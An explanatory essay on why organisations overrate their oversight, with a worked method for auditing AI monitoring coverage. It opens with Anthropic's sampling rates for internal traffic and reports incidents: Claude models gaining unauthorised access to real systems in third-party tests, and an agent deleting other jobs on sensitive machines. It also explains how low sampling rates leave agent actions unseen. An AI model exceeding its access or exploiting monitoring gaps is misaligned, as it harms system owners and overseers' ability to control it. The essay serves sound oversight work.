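Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a separate rate for each type of internal traffic in its August 2026 Risk Report, instead of a single figure. The table simplifies the summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

| Internal traffic | What the monitoring model reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | The output only | All |
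| Output with extended reasoning and signs that the model was using tools | The output only | 5% |
| Actions with significant effects by common coding agents | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The prompt and the output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

Anthropic could truthfully have advertised any of these five rates as its coverage of some class of traffic. Most are lower than 99.9 per cent, but seeing them all is far more useful than seeing that figure alone, because a reader can ask which traffic carries the most risk and look up how much of it the monitor reads.

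A low sampling rate is enough to estimate roughly how common a problem is, as Facebook does with a small sample of views, but it is a poor way to catch a particular event. At 0.2 per cent, the monitor reads one request in 500. If an agent does something harmful over 100 requests and the system samples each request independently, the monitor has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of reading at least one of them.

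According to ai.rud.is, all the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misbehaving models happened in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at only 0.2 per cent. In three of the incidents Anthropic disclosed this summer, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests run by an outside organisation. Anthropic found these through an investigation it began in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

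In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use, and its monitoring did not cover the further agents that the first one started. One of those agents deleted many other jobs running there, and people noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. ai.rud.is reports that new controls would very likely have blocked the agent, though monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

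A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological requests were off for traffic from outside contractors who rate its models' answers, which covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so the absence of alerts looked like good behaviour. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

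Anthropic's known oversight gaps are better documented largely because Anthropic documented them, so they don't show that it oversees its AI worse than companies that disclose less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on private information about how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI monitor their internal AI, but METR deliberately avoided inviting safety comparisons between them. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended its monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", but did not give a percentage.

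## Why do organisations overrate their own oversight?

Outsiders who checked areas as different as financial controls, government inventories and AI companies' monitoring usually found less oversight than the organisation had claimed. Several causes could explain this, and most don't require anyone to lie. Much of the best evidence comes from outside AI, in fields where researchers can compare an organisation's records with what happened.

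### Counting only what is already known

An organisation usually measures its oversight by listing the systems it knows about and counting how many it monitors. A system typically gets on the list through something like a contract or a security review, which also tends to make it easier to monitor. A tool that an employee signed up for with a personal email address has been through neither. The systems missing from the list are therefore likely to be monitored less, so good coverage of the list is weak evidence of good coverage elsewhere. In the extreme case, the list is empty. New York City's buildings department reported no AI, although it let façade inspectors use it.

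Measuring what such a list leaves out requires starting from a different source. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for hospitals. Hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, must track the harm that medical care causes. They rely heavily on incident reports, which nurses and other staff file when they notice a problem.

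HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) compared hospitals' incident reports with harm found in patients' medical records. Investigators took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Physicians read the records of cases flagged in a first screening and identified 302 instances of harm, ranging from temporary problems that needed treatment to deaths. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured each one. The hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, which gives a national estimate of 14 per cent. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability.

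The true share may be a little higher, because hospitals had to find records about two years old and may have been reluctant to hand some over.

Staff had reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related harms. A fall happens at a particular moment and is hard to miss, while an infection develops over days. Some administrators worried that this skew would draw money towards preventing falls and away from problems such as blood clots. An AI inventory is probably skewed similarly, towards products somebody remembers buying and away from features that appeared in an update.

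### Narrow definitions

An organisation can know about a case and still not count it, because somebody decided it wasn't "AI", "high-risk" or "reportable". HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported each event. The shares in the table total slightly over 100 per cent because of rounding.

| What happened | Share of all harmful events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
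| Staff commonly report such events but did not report this one | 25% |
| Staff did not think it was reportable: | |
| – nobody had made an obvious error | 12% |
| – it was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| – it did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| – it was not on the hospital's list of events to report | 9% |
| – such events are frequent | 8% |
| – symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
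| – the patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| – no reason given | 2% |

Events that staff did not think reportable made up 62 per cent of the total, more than twice the share that they would normally have reported but didn't. These explanations came from administrators, who were guessing what their staff had thought two years earlier and may have preferred to blame a misunderstanding rather than a busy ward. Misunderstanding is still plausible, because none of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report. The hospitals told staff to report any harm, and many staff seem to have taken that to mean any mistake.

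HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49 per cent of 266 events, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured another 16 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The capture rate was therefore between 35 and 51 per cent, up from 14 per cent in the earlier study. Some of that improvement may come from the second study also counting other ways of detecting harm, such as reviews of medical records, which flagged 54 per cent of the captured events.

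Hospital staff did not consider 46 per cent of the events they missed to be harm, mostly because the events were known complications or side effects. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that several hospitals required staff to record only harm that led to serious injury or death. Staff had captured 94 events and accepted that they should have captured only about 10 more, or 8 per cent of those they missed. The hospitals had therefore caught roughly nine tenths of what they should have by their own standards, but about half at best by HHS OIG's.

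There is some reason to leave out expected harms. If a drug makes half of all patients feel sick, a hospital learns little from a separate report on each one. But a rule that excludes common harms also hides the ones most worth reducing. HHS OIG asked for a national list of reportable events in 2012, and 13 years later it was still asking federal agencies to agree on what counts as harm.

The label "high-impact" may hide AI systems in the same way. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 have that label. That proportion, about an eighth, may be right, but an auditor who examines only those 445 can't discover whether any of the other 3,166 should have the label too.

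### Mistaking a policy for a working control

A written policy is easy to produce and inspect, so managers and inspectors are tempted to treat it as evidence that people follow it and that it works. All 189 hospitals in the 2012 study had a system for reporting harm. Accreditors had approved 98 per cent of them under standards that include tracking harm, yet the systems missed about six harms in seven.

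The accreditors told HHS OIG that they looked at how hospitals used information about harm, and would examine how hospitals collected it only if they saw signs of a problem. This is a poor way to find missing reports, because a hospital that records few incidents will seem to have few problems.

Inspections can also change what organisations build. In testimony to Congress, Cunningham (2025) argues that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has unintentionally led companies to design controls "for auditability rather than effectiveness". Caputo describes something similar in administrative law, where courts often lack the expertise to judge whether a technical decision is right, so they check whether the agency followed the proper procedure and kept a record. Both are arguments by legal commentators, and neither measures how often well-documented controls fail, but the hospital figures suggest that such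 controls can fail on a large scale.

A policy on AI use can fail even among the people most likely to know it. In early 2026, the acting director of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, put documents meant only for official use into the public version of ChatGPT, according to Compare the Cloud's *Executives Say AI Risk Is Under Control*. The agency's policy did not prevent this, though its monitoring flagged the upload within a week.

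### Choosing the test

People often influence how others measure their work, and a series of defensible choices can add up to a flattering result. Ski resorts, for example, measure their own snowfall, and skiers use the figures to decide where to go. Zinman and Zitzewitz's *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (2016) compared these figures with government data over four winters and found that the resorts reported 12 to 23 per cent more snow.

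At a typical resort, employees measure the snow and pass the readings to the marketing department, which publishes a figure. Some resorts take readings at several heights, so marketing staff could publish one from halfway up the mountain on Wednesday and one from the summit on Saturday, and both would be real measurements. Staff could also round up. Zinman and Zitzewitz could not tell which of these happened.

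AI companies have similar freedom when they pick a coverage figure. OpenAI's 99.9 per cent, for example, was a share of internal coding traffic only. A company that faces an outside test can sometimes also choose a more lenient tester. In *Don't make me look bad*, Cowle and Rowe (2019) found that companies leaving an audit office that often reported material weaknesses were more likely to move to one that seldom did.

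### Bad news rarely reaches the top

Someone who notices a problem usually tells a supervisor, who decides whether to pass it on. If reports go through four people and each passes on 80 per cent of what they hear, only about 41 per cent reach the top (0.8⁴). This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because each person only has to drop a few reports that seem minor or that describe problems a colleague has already fixed. Senior managers may then take the silence to mean that all is well.

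Hospitals lost information this way even after staff had filed a report. In the 2012 study, the people responsible for patient safety had no access to information about a quarter of the 40 reported events. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 and changed a policy after five. In the 2025 study, HHS OIG had enough information to follow up 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the investigations led to improvements. Hospitals seem to have captured more harm in the later study but investigated a smaller share of it, although both samples are small. Their reasons for not investigating were much the same as for not recording events, for example that the harm was a known risk of the treatment.

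Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to the authorities, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Regulators relying on mandatory reports would therefore have learned of five of the 266 harms, partly because the rules require so few reports.

This kind of filtering could help explain why American executives in Heimdal's survey were about four times as likely as mid-level staff to say AI risk was under control. But the survey did not track whether warnings from mid-level staff reached executives.

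### Admitting a weakness costs more than missing one

An organisation that discloses a weakness gives regulators and litigants evidence that it knew about the problem, while one that never looked can later say it didn't know. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) tested whether companies are penalised for disclosing weaknesses.

The study covered 659 companies that had to correct their published accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Before the correction, 134 of them had disclosed a material weakness in their financial controls, as the law requires. The other 525 had not, and 314 of those admitted to a weakness only when they corrected the accounts. The table compares what happened to the companies that disclosed a weakness beforehand and to the rest, using figures from the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*.

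| Consequence | How much more likely for companies that had disclosed a weakness |
|---|---|
| The SEC took enforcement action | About 6% |
| Shareholders brought a class action | 5 to 10% |
| The company replaced top managers | 15 to 26% |
| The company changed its auditor | 6 to 9% |

Rice and colleagues allowed for how large the errors were, how long they lasted and how the stock market reacted. The results were similar when they looked only at companies with signs of deliberate misreporting. Their explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

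Some of the difference may arise because companies that disclosed weaknesses were worse run in ways the study could not measure, or because a board that learns of weak controls has good reason to replace the finance director. But the law can encourage disclosure only if companies are punished more for staying silent than for disclosing, and the study found no sign that they were.

The results don't prove that silence is better overall, because the study included only companies whose published accounts turned out to be wrong. A company that discloses a weakness and repairs it may never have to correct anything. Suppose that silence carries a 10 per cent chance of a later correction, and that disclosure and repair reduce this to 5 per cent. Even if the penalty were a fifth larger after disclosure, the expected penalty would fall from 10 per cent of the original penalty to 6 per cent (5% × 1.2).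 However, disclosure brings lost confidence and awkward questions immediately, while the correction it avoids might have come years later under different managers.

### Believing one's own figures

Bad incentives can bias an assessment without anyone being consciously dishonest. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most professionals don't notice the gradual build-up of pressure to slant their conclusions, a process it calls "moral seduction". If this is right, a manager's sincere assurance that an assessment was objective is very weak evidence that it was.

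Experiments give this theory some support. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm five accounting cases with no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting in 29 per cent of cases and the second in 21 per cent. When the auditors worked out the correct figures for themselves, the first group's figures also favoured the company more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

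This was a weak test of loyalty because the client existed only on paper. The auditors were also on their guard. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after auditing Enron, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias". A real client who pays fees could well have a stronger effect.

The second experiment shows more directly that people believe their own slanted figures. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public and assigned each to be the buyer of a company, its seller, or an agent for one of them. All participants read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value and earned a bonus if their estimate was close to the view of impartial experts.

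| | Value of the company |
|---|---|
| Private estimate by sellers' agents (average) | $17.6 million |
| Estimate by impartial experts | $14 million |
| Private estimate by buyers' agents (average) | $9.8 million |

The agents had no reason to slant these private estimates and could lose money by doing so. They knew their role might have influenced them but badly underestimated how much. On average, buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $130,000, when their estimates were about $4.2 million below the experts'. Whether the agents received a fixed fee or shared in their clients' profits made no significant difference.

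A third experiment, with another 112 people, produced a similar gap. 57 per cent of the agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25 per cent were right.

The bonus for accuracy was only $3, or $6 for those who bet, and most participants were in their twenties and had no professional training. People with careers at stake might try harder to be accurate. But they also spend years in their roles, while the participants became partisan within a single session. A security manager who has argued for a monitoring system, bought it and defended its budget is in a worse position to judge it than someone who has just taken a side.

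### Ignorance or incentive?

The remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. Better inventory software will help people who don't know what they are missing, but not people who would rather not find out. The errors provide some evidence of the cause.

Honest mistakes should both overstate and understate oversight, while self-interest makes overstatement more likely. The direction of errors is therefore a good test of motive in matters of judgement, such as how serious a flaw is, and managers' ratings of their own financial controls did tend to be lenient. The test works badly for inventories, because an organisation can't list a system it doesn't know about, so a careless but honest one will still overstate its coverage. Wrongly included items are more informative. Two of the federal inventories that GAO examined included items that weren't AI, which looks much more like confusion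 than concealment.

Errors that grow with the stakes are better evidence of incentives. Ski resorts reported about 22 per cent more new snow at weekends than on weekdays, although government estimates showed no significant difference. More people are free to choose where to ski at weekends. Ignorance can't explain why resorts would misreport their own snowfall mainly on those days. Resorts with more terrain for experts, who care most about fresh snow, exaggerated more, as did resorts that didn't offer a refund.

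The same pattern appears in company accounts. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, found that companies with weak controls were less likely to admit it when they needed outside funding. Hospital staff, by contrast, were about as likely to report serious harm as temporary harm. If they had mainly been avoiding blame, they would probably have reported a smaller share of the serious cases. This suggests misunderstanding, though staff could have been both more alert to serious harm and more afraid to report it, with the two effects cancelling out.

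Errors that don't grow with the stakes may still come from bias. In the valuation experiments, belonging to a side was enough to distort people's estimates, and paying them more for a favourable outcome had no clear additional effect.

Third, if people merely lack information, clear instructions and better records should solve most of the problem. Two cases are consistent with this. Hospital staff reported every fall, which safety training often emphasises. The federal agency that had denied using outside face recognition corrected itself after polling its employees.

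If the incentive is the problem, errors may persist until someone else can check the figures. An earlier version of the ski study, Zinman and Zitzewitz (2012), found that exaggeration fell sharply, especially at resorts with good reception, after an iPhone app made it easier for skiers to share conditions on the slopes. Resorts learned nothing new about their own snow from the app, but it made their exaggeration easier to catch. This result deserves some caution because the summary of the 2016 version omits it.

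China's air pollution records changed even more abruptly when cities switched to automatic monitoring. Because the cities switched on different dates, Greenstone, He and colleagues, in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, could compare reported levels of airborne particles just before and just after each switch. Reported pollution immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier ones had been about a quarter too low. Cities with worse pollution had under-reported it more, which suggests that incentives played a part, though automation may also have corrected honest errors.

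Most claims about AI oversight are too recent for anyone to apply these tests properly, and motives can be mixed. The IRS criminal investigators who left seven AI tools out of the agency's inventory had misunderstood the policy and were also worried about revealing their methods.

### Do auditors exaggerate?

Auditors have incentives too. A public auditor who reports that an agency is doing fine will get little press coverage, and a researcher who finds that managers assess themselves accurately may struggle to publish. If clean results attract no attention, the gap between claims and reality will look larger than it is. Relias Media's *The OIG on incident reporting* criticised the 2012 hospital report for its "inflammatory" title, which helped it get coverage in the consumer press.

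This objection is strong against the audits of government AI, because many of them began with a suspicion that something was wrong. It is even stronger against surveys by companies that sell monitoring software.

The objection is much weaker against the commercial firms that audit companies' controls, because their clients tend to punish them for finding faults. Cowle and Rowe found that for each additional material weakness an audit office reported, its number of clients grew 2.2 per cent less over the next year and its fees grew 6.1 per cent less. They excluded clients that left after receiving a bad report, so the figures mainly reflect how other companies reacted. The published version, Cowle and Rowe (2022), adds that offices recovered some of the lost growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions.

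Individual auditors can also lose clients and fees after reporting weak controls. Ho's *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners* describes research by Bakke, Cowle, Rowe and Wilkins on audit opinions from 2017 to 2020. Partners who had given an adverse opinion on a client's controls were more likely to lose a client to another partner in their firm. Their total fees from public companies also grew 14.7 per cent less, or about $480,000 for the average partner. Some of these partners may have been difficult to work with for other reasons, but an auditor facing such losses still has more reason to overlook a doubtful weakness than to report one that doesn't exist.

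Publication bias can't explain the results for financial controls as a whole, because listed companies must publish their auditor's opinion whether it is good or bad, and the great majority are good. Bedard and Graham's data require more caution because they came from audit firms. That concern doesn't apply to Rice and Weber's finding that only a minority of companies disclosed their weaknesses in time, because the companies in their study had later corrected their own accounts.

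The hospital studies also hold up fairly well against the objection. HHS OIG chose patients at random, and physicians identified the harm before anyone asked whether the hospital had recorded it. If hospitals had captured 90 per cent of the events, the same method would have shown it. The 2012 study still shows a large gap if we answer the criticism that physicians defined harm too broadly, by including events nobody could have prevented, and remove every event that staff did not consider reportable. That leaves the 14 per cent they reported and the 25 per cent they would normally have reported but did not, so they caught only a little over a third (14 ÷ 39) by their own standards. The 2025 study is more vulnerable to this criticism, because the same adjustment removes most of its gap.

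Automatic pollution readings and government snow estimates aren't produced to discredit anyone's self-reports, although academics may have been more eager to write about dishonest ski resorts than honest ones. Together with the hospital studies and the financial data, these measurements make it very likely that self-assessments tend to be too generous. This evidence can't show how large the error is for AI. Measuring that would require a random sample of an organisation's AI activity, drawn from records independent of its inventory, and nobody seems to have published one.

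## How can a claim about monitoring coverage be audited?

Auditors can measure how far one organisation overstates its coverage with fairly ordinary techniques. They work in this order:

1. Fix the claim in writing.
2. Build the population from records that nobody compiled to support the claim.
3. Check whether each AI system in those records is in the inventory.
4. Sample activity on the monitored systems to see whether the monitoring worked.
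5. Plant harmless test cases.
6. Follow flagged cases to a decision.
7. Report the result and its limits.

The example throughout is an invented firm whose inventory lists 200 AI systems. Its security team monitors 196 of them, and the firm tells customers that it monitors 98 per cent of its AI.

### Fix the claim in writing

The auditor first asks the firm to sign a precise version of its claim, such as this:

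> From 1 January to 31 March, our monitoring system examined usage records from at least 98 per cent of the AI systems that employees and contractors used for the firm's work.

This version specifies what the firm counts as monitoring, what the 98 per cent is a share of and which period it covers. Some firms will want to lower the figure once they see the claim spelled out. A claim covering three months is also harder to meet than one covering a single day, because the firm can't prepare by repairing everything the night before.

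The auditor and the firm should agree on what counts as an AI system before anyone looks for unlisted ones. Otherwise the firm can claim that any unlisted system the audit finds isn't AI. The definition should also cover what readers care about, which the criteria behind Meta's attested figures did not.

### Build the population from independent records

Financial auditors also have to look for items missing from a list, such as bills a company has left out of its accounts. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on sampling, tells them to start from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, they might take payments the company made after the year end and check whether the accounts had included the bill for each one.

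Several kinds of record can do the same job for AI.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Payments, including expense claims | AI services that departments or individual employees bought |
| Sign-on records | Outside services that staff open with a work account |
| Network logs | Connections between work devices and AI services |
| Access keys (passwords that programs use to send requests to a model) | Software and agents that the firm's own engineers built |

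These records are useful because people keep them for other reasons. A finance clerk records a card payment to balance the books and has no stake in the coverage figure. The auditor should take the records directly from the finance or sign-on system, because a security team preparing the extract may leave out entries it considers irrelevant.

No single record is enough to audit a claim about monitoring coverage. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), network records and software inventories each show only part of the unapproved AI agents on staff computers. Adaptive Security's *Shadow AI Audit Checklist* (2026) also lists cloud, sign-on and purchasing records as incomplete. As a vendor, Adaptive Security has an interest in making the search sound laborious, but it is probably right that these records are incomplete.

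Most of the work is matching records. An invoice may name a reseller instead of the product, two departments may have bought the same tool under different names, and one payment to a large software company may cover five AI features. The auditor has to merge duplicates and remove anything outside the agreed definition. Suppose this leaves 150 AI systems in the independent records.

### Run the completeness test

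The auditor now checks the 150 systems in the firm's inventory against the 200 already counted and finds 100 matches. The other 50 had not been counted, so the firm has at least 250 AI systems (200 + 50).

The auditor has to check whether monitoring reaches any of the 50 unlisted systems, because a filter on the firm's network can cover a tool that nobody has listed. If it reaches none, the firm monitors 196 of at least 250 systems, so its coverage is at most about 78 per cent. The auditor can then reject the claim of 98 per cent without a statistical estimate.

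The auditor should also pick systems from the inventory and confirm that people still use them, because a firm can raise its coverage figure by keeping retired systems on the list and counting them as monitored. In this example, all 200 are in use.

### Estimate what both sources missed

Some AI systems are probably in neither source. *The completeness of national hip and knee replacement registers* makes the same point about medical records, where merging two lists leaves out anything absent from both. Statisticians can estimate how many are missing with capture-recapture, a method that comes from counting animals. In the 1890s the Danish scientist Johannes Petersen used it to estimate how many plaice lived in a fjord. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If half the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains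 about half of all the fish.

The inventory is the first catch here and the independent records are the second:

estimated total = systems in the inventory × systems in the independent records ÷ systems in both

For the firm, this gives 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300. The independent records include half of the systems in the inventory (100 of 200). If they also include half of the systems outside it, then their 150 systems are half of the total. About 50 systems are therefore in neither source, and the firm monitors 196 of 300, or 65 per cent.

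The completeness test gives the same answer more directly. It found 100 of the 150 independently recorded systems in the inventory, which suggests that the inventory holds about ⅔ of all the firm's systems. 98 per cent × ⅔ is about 65 per cent.

A standard margin of error, which accounts only for chance, gives a total of roughly 276 to 323 systems, and therefore coverage of 61 to 71 per cent. That range is correct only if the method's assumptions hold, and they seldom hold exactly.

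*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions:

- **Independence.** Being in one source does not make a case more or less likely to be in the other.
- **Correct matching.** Researchers can tell when two entries refer to the same case.
- **Equal chances.** Every case is as likely as any other to appear in a given source.
- **A closed population.** Cases don't join or leave between the two counts.

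The last condition is fairly easy to satisfy if both sources cover the same three months. Matching systems across the two sources takes more care. If the auditor fails to recognise 10 of the 100 shared systems, the overlap falls to 90 and the estimated total rises to 333. If the auditor wrongly matches 10 pairs of different systems, the total falls to 273.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail, and when it does, the estimate usually overstates the firm's coverage. When a department buys an AI tool through the normal process, the purchase leaves a payment record and prompts somebody to add the tool to the inventory. A free tool may appear in neither. The two sources therefore overlap more than independent ones would, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimated total number of tools is too low.

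Suppose the firm's staff also use 100 free tools that could not appear in either source. The auditor would still find 200 systems in one source, 150 in the other and 100 in both, and calculate a total of 300. The true total would be 400, and true coverage 49 per cent.

Epidemiologists have the same worry. *Legionnaires’ disease* examines how fully Belgian doctors and laboratories reported cases. The microbiologists who supplied its second list of cases were also legally required to report to the first. According to the study, this could make the estimated number of cases too low and reporting look more complete than it was.

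An auditor who searches mainly in departments where the inventory looks thin will instead find too little overlap and overestimate the total. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because dependence between sources can't be detected with only two.

With only two sources, the auditor can at least show how much the answer depends on the assumption. The table compares the odds that a system in the inventory appears in the independent records with the odds for a system that isn't in the inventory.

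| Assumption | Systems in neither source | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sources together missed nothing | 0 | 250 | 78% |
| The odds are the same (independence) | 50 | 300 | 65% |
| The odds are twice as high for listed systems | 100 | 350 | 56% |
| The odds are four times as high for listed systems | 200 | 450 | 44% |

### Does capture-recapture work on real records?

Norway's records of deaths at work allow a rough check of the formula. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) compares the Labour Inspection Authority's register for 2000 to 2003 with three others. The law requires employers to report such deaths to the authority, which had recorded 171. The national register of causes of death had 141, of which 98 were also in the authority's register, so the formula gives 171 × 141 ÷ 98 = 246. A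 similar calculation with a register of public compensation claims gives 265. Combining all four registers gave 246 deaths.

Gjertsen and colleagues conclude that the estimates were highly valid. The exact match is partly luck, because the combined count is only a minimum. If some deaths were missing from all four registers, the estimate of 246 was too low. Still, it was far closer to the truth than the official 171. The researchers could match people by their national identity numbers, but AI tools have no equivalent identifier.

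In an experiment with AI agents, the method failed badly when its sources depended on each other. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the programs that passed on their logs. A separate ledger recorded the true number of actions. When the estimate compared the logs with the changes the agents had left behind, its 95 per cent margin of error included the true number in 269 of 277 runs. When it compared two logs that lost records in the same outages, the margin included the true number in only 10 runs. The two-log estimate was on average 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

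Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting all of them as failures lowers the success rate in the good result from 97 to 90 per cent. But no such adjustment could make the result from the two dependent logs good. An auditor should therefore prefer two very different records, such as payments and network logs, to two that the same team or software produces.

### Check that the monitoring worked

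So far the auditor has accepted the firm's word that it monitors 196 systems. To test this, the auditor picks chat sessions, agent runs and other activity at random from the whole three months and checks whether the monitoring system received and examined each item.

The auditor must pick the items from the AI systems' own records. A sample picked from the monitoring system would contain only items that had reached it, so it could never have revealed the events that OpenAI's monitoring skipped.

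The number of items to sample depends on the failure rate that the auditor wants to rule out. Suppose the monitoring fails on 5 per cent of items. Each randomly chosen item then has a 95 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that 59 items all pass is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. So if all 59 pass, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of items needed, which is 60 for 5 per cent and 150 for 2 per cent.

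Even one failure weakens the conclusion considerably. The table gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence. Its figures come from McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*.

| Items tested | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
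| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

These numbers apply to a large population, and they barely change between ten thousand sessions and ten million. The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding items until the result looks acceptable will eventually pass a bad system.

Auditors have to judge what failure rate to tolerate. The PCAOB suggests that financial auditors might accept 5 per cent or less if they mean to rely heavily on a control, and 10 per cent or more if they also have other evidence. Neither figure is obviously right for AI, where a single missed action by an agent could matter more than a thousand missed chats.

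A clean sample can also hide a serious breakdown. If monitoring stopped for two weeks of a year, it would miss about 4 per cent of the activity, and a random sample of 59 items would have roughly a one in ten chance of including none of the missed activity. The auditor should therefore also look for gaps in the dates of the monitoring records.

Auditors won't be able to test some items as planned, perhaps because the firm has deleted the records. The Australian standard-setter AUASB tells them to treat such an item as a failure if they can't find another suitable way to test it. Otherwise, a firm could improve its audit result by keeping poor records.

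### Plant test cases

The sample can show that the monitoring system examined a session, but it usually can't show whether the system would have recognised a violation, because real violations are too rare to be likely to appear in the sample. If one session in 1,000 contains a violation, a sample of 59 sessions has about a 94 per cent chance of containing none.

Auditors can test a claim about monitoring coverage by planting violations of their own. For example, a test employee might paste invented customer records into a chatbot, or an agent in a test account might try to open an empty folder that it has no permission to use. Neither would harm anyone. A senior manager has to authorise the test, but the people who review flags shouldn't know about it, or they will be more alert than usual.

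Suppose the auditor plants 40 cases, spread at random across the 196 monitored systems and the three months, and tracks how far each one gets.

| Stage | Cases remaining |
|---|---|
| The auditor planted the case | 40 |
| Records of it reached the monitoring system | 39 |
| The monitoring system flagged it | 32 |
| The flag passed later filters and reached a human reviewer | 28 |
| The reviewer recognised a violation and escalated it | 24 |
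| Someone acted on it within the firm's one-day deadline | 21 |

The firm acted in time on 21 of 40 cases, or 52.5 per cent. With 65 per cent coverage, it would act in time on about 34 per cent of all violations (0.65 × 0.525). This assumes that violations are equally common in monitored and unmonitored systems, and that nobody catches violations in unmonitored systems by other means.

With only forty cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 37 to 67 per cent, which puts the overall figure between 24 and 44 per cent. Even the top of that range is less than half of the 98 per cent that customers heard.

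The 34 per cent already accounts for missing records. Each planted case started as ordinary activity on a monitored system, so if its records went missing, as happened with one of the 40, the auditor has already counted it among the 19 failures. Multiplying the 34 per cent by the sample's result, to allow for failures that the sample of 59 items might have missed, would count the same losses twice. The sample is still useful because it tests the delivery of records on real activity and helps to locate a fault.

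An auditor can also feed invented transcripts directly into the monitoring system. This is easier to arrange and avoids letting an agent misbehave on live systems, but it skips the stage at which records can get lost. The auditor therefore has to multiply the detection rate by the share of real activity that reaches the monitor.

A high detection rate can also be worthless, because a monitoring system that flags every session will catch all 40 cases but raise more false alarms than reviewers can read. The auditor should therefore report how many flags the system raises on ordinary work and how many of those reviewers read.

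The SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004) distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an error from happening, from detective controls, which find it afterwards. If a filter blocks the invented customer records before they leave the employee's computer, the firm has handled the case well, but the auditor has learned nothing about its monitoring, so blocked cases belong in a separate row of the count.

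### Follow flagged cases to a decision

Planted cases test only the violations that the auditor thought of. To see how the firm handles other violations, the auditor picks some of the quarter's real flags at random and finds out who opened each one, when, what they decided and whether anything changed as a result.

Flags that reviewers dismissed deserve particular attention. A second reviewer can judge them again without seeing the first verdict. If the two reviewers often disagree, either the rules are unclear or someone has been closing flags without reading them. The closing times may show which, since a reviewer who closed forty flags in two minutes probably did not read them.

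The auditor also has to decide what counts as action. An email telling an employee to be careful might be enough if they pasted a phone number, but not if an agent deleted a colleague's files.

### Count systems, sessions or risk

The 65 per cent figure gives every system equal weight. Suppose the auditor can also estimate how much staff use each system and which systems could do serious damage.

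| What the auditor counts | Monitored | Total | Coverage | Share of violations acted on, if violations are spread the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
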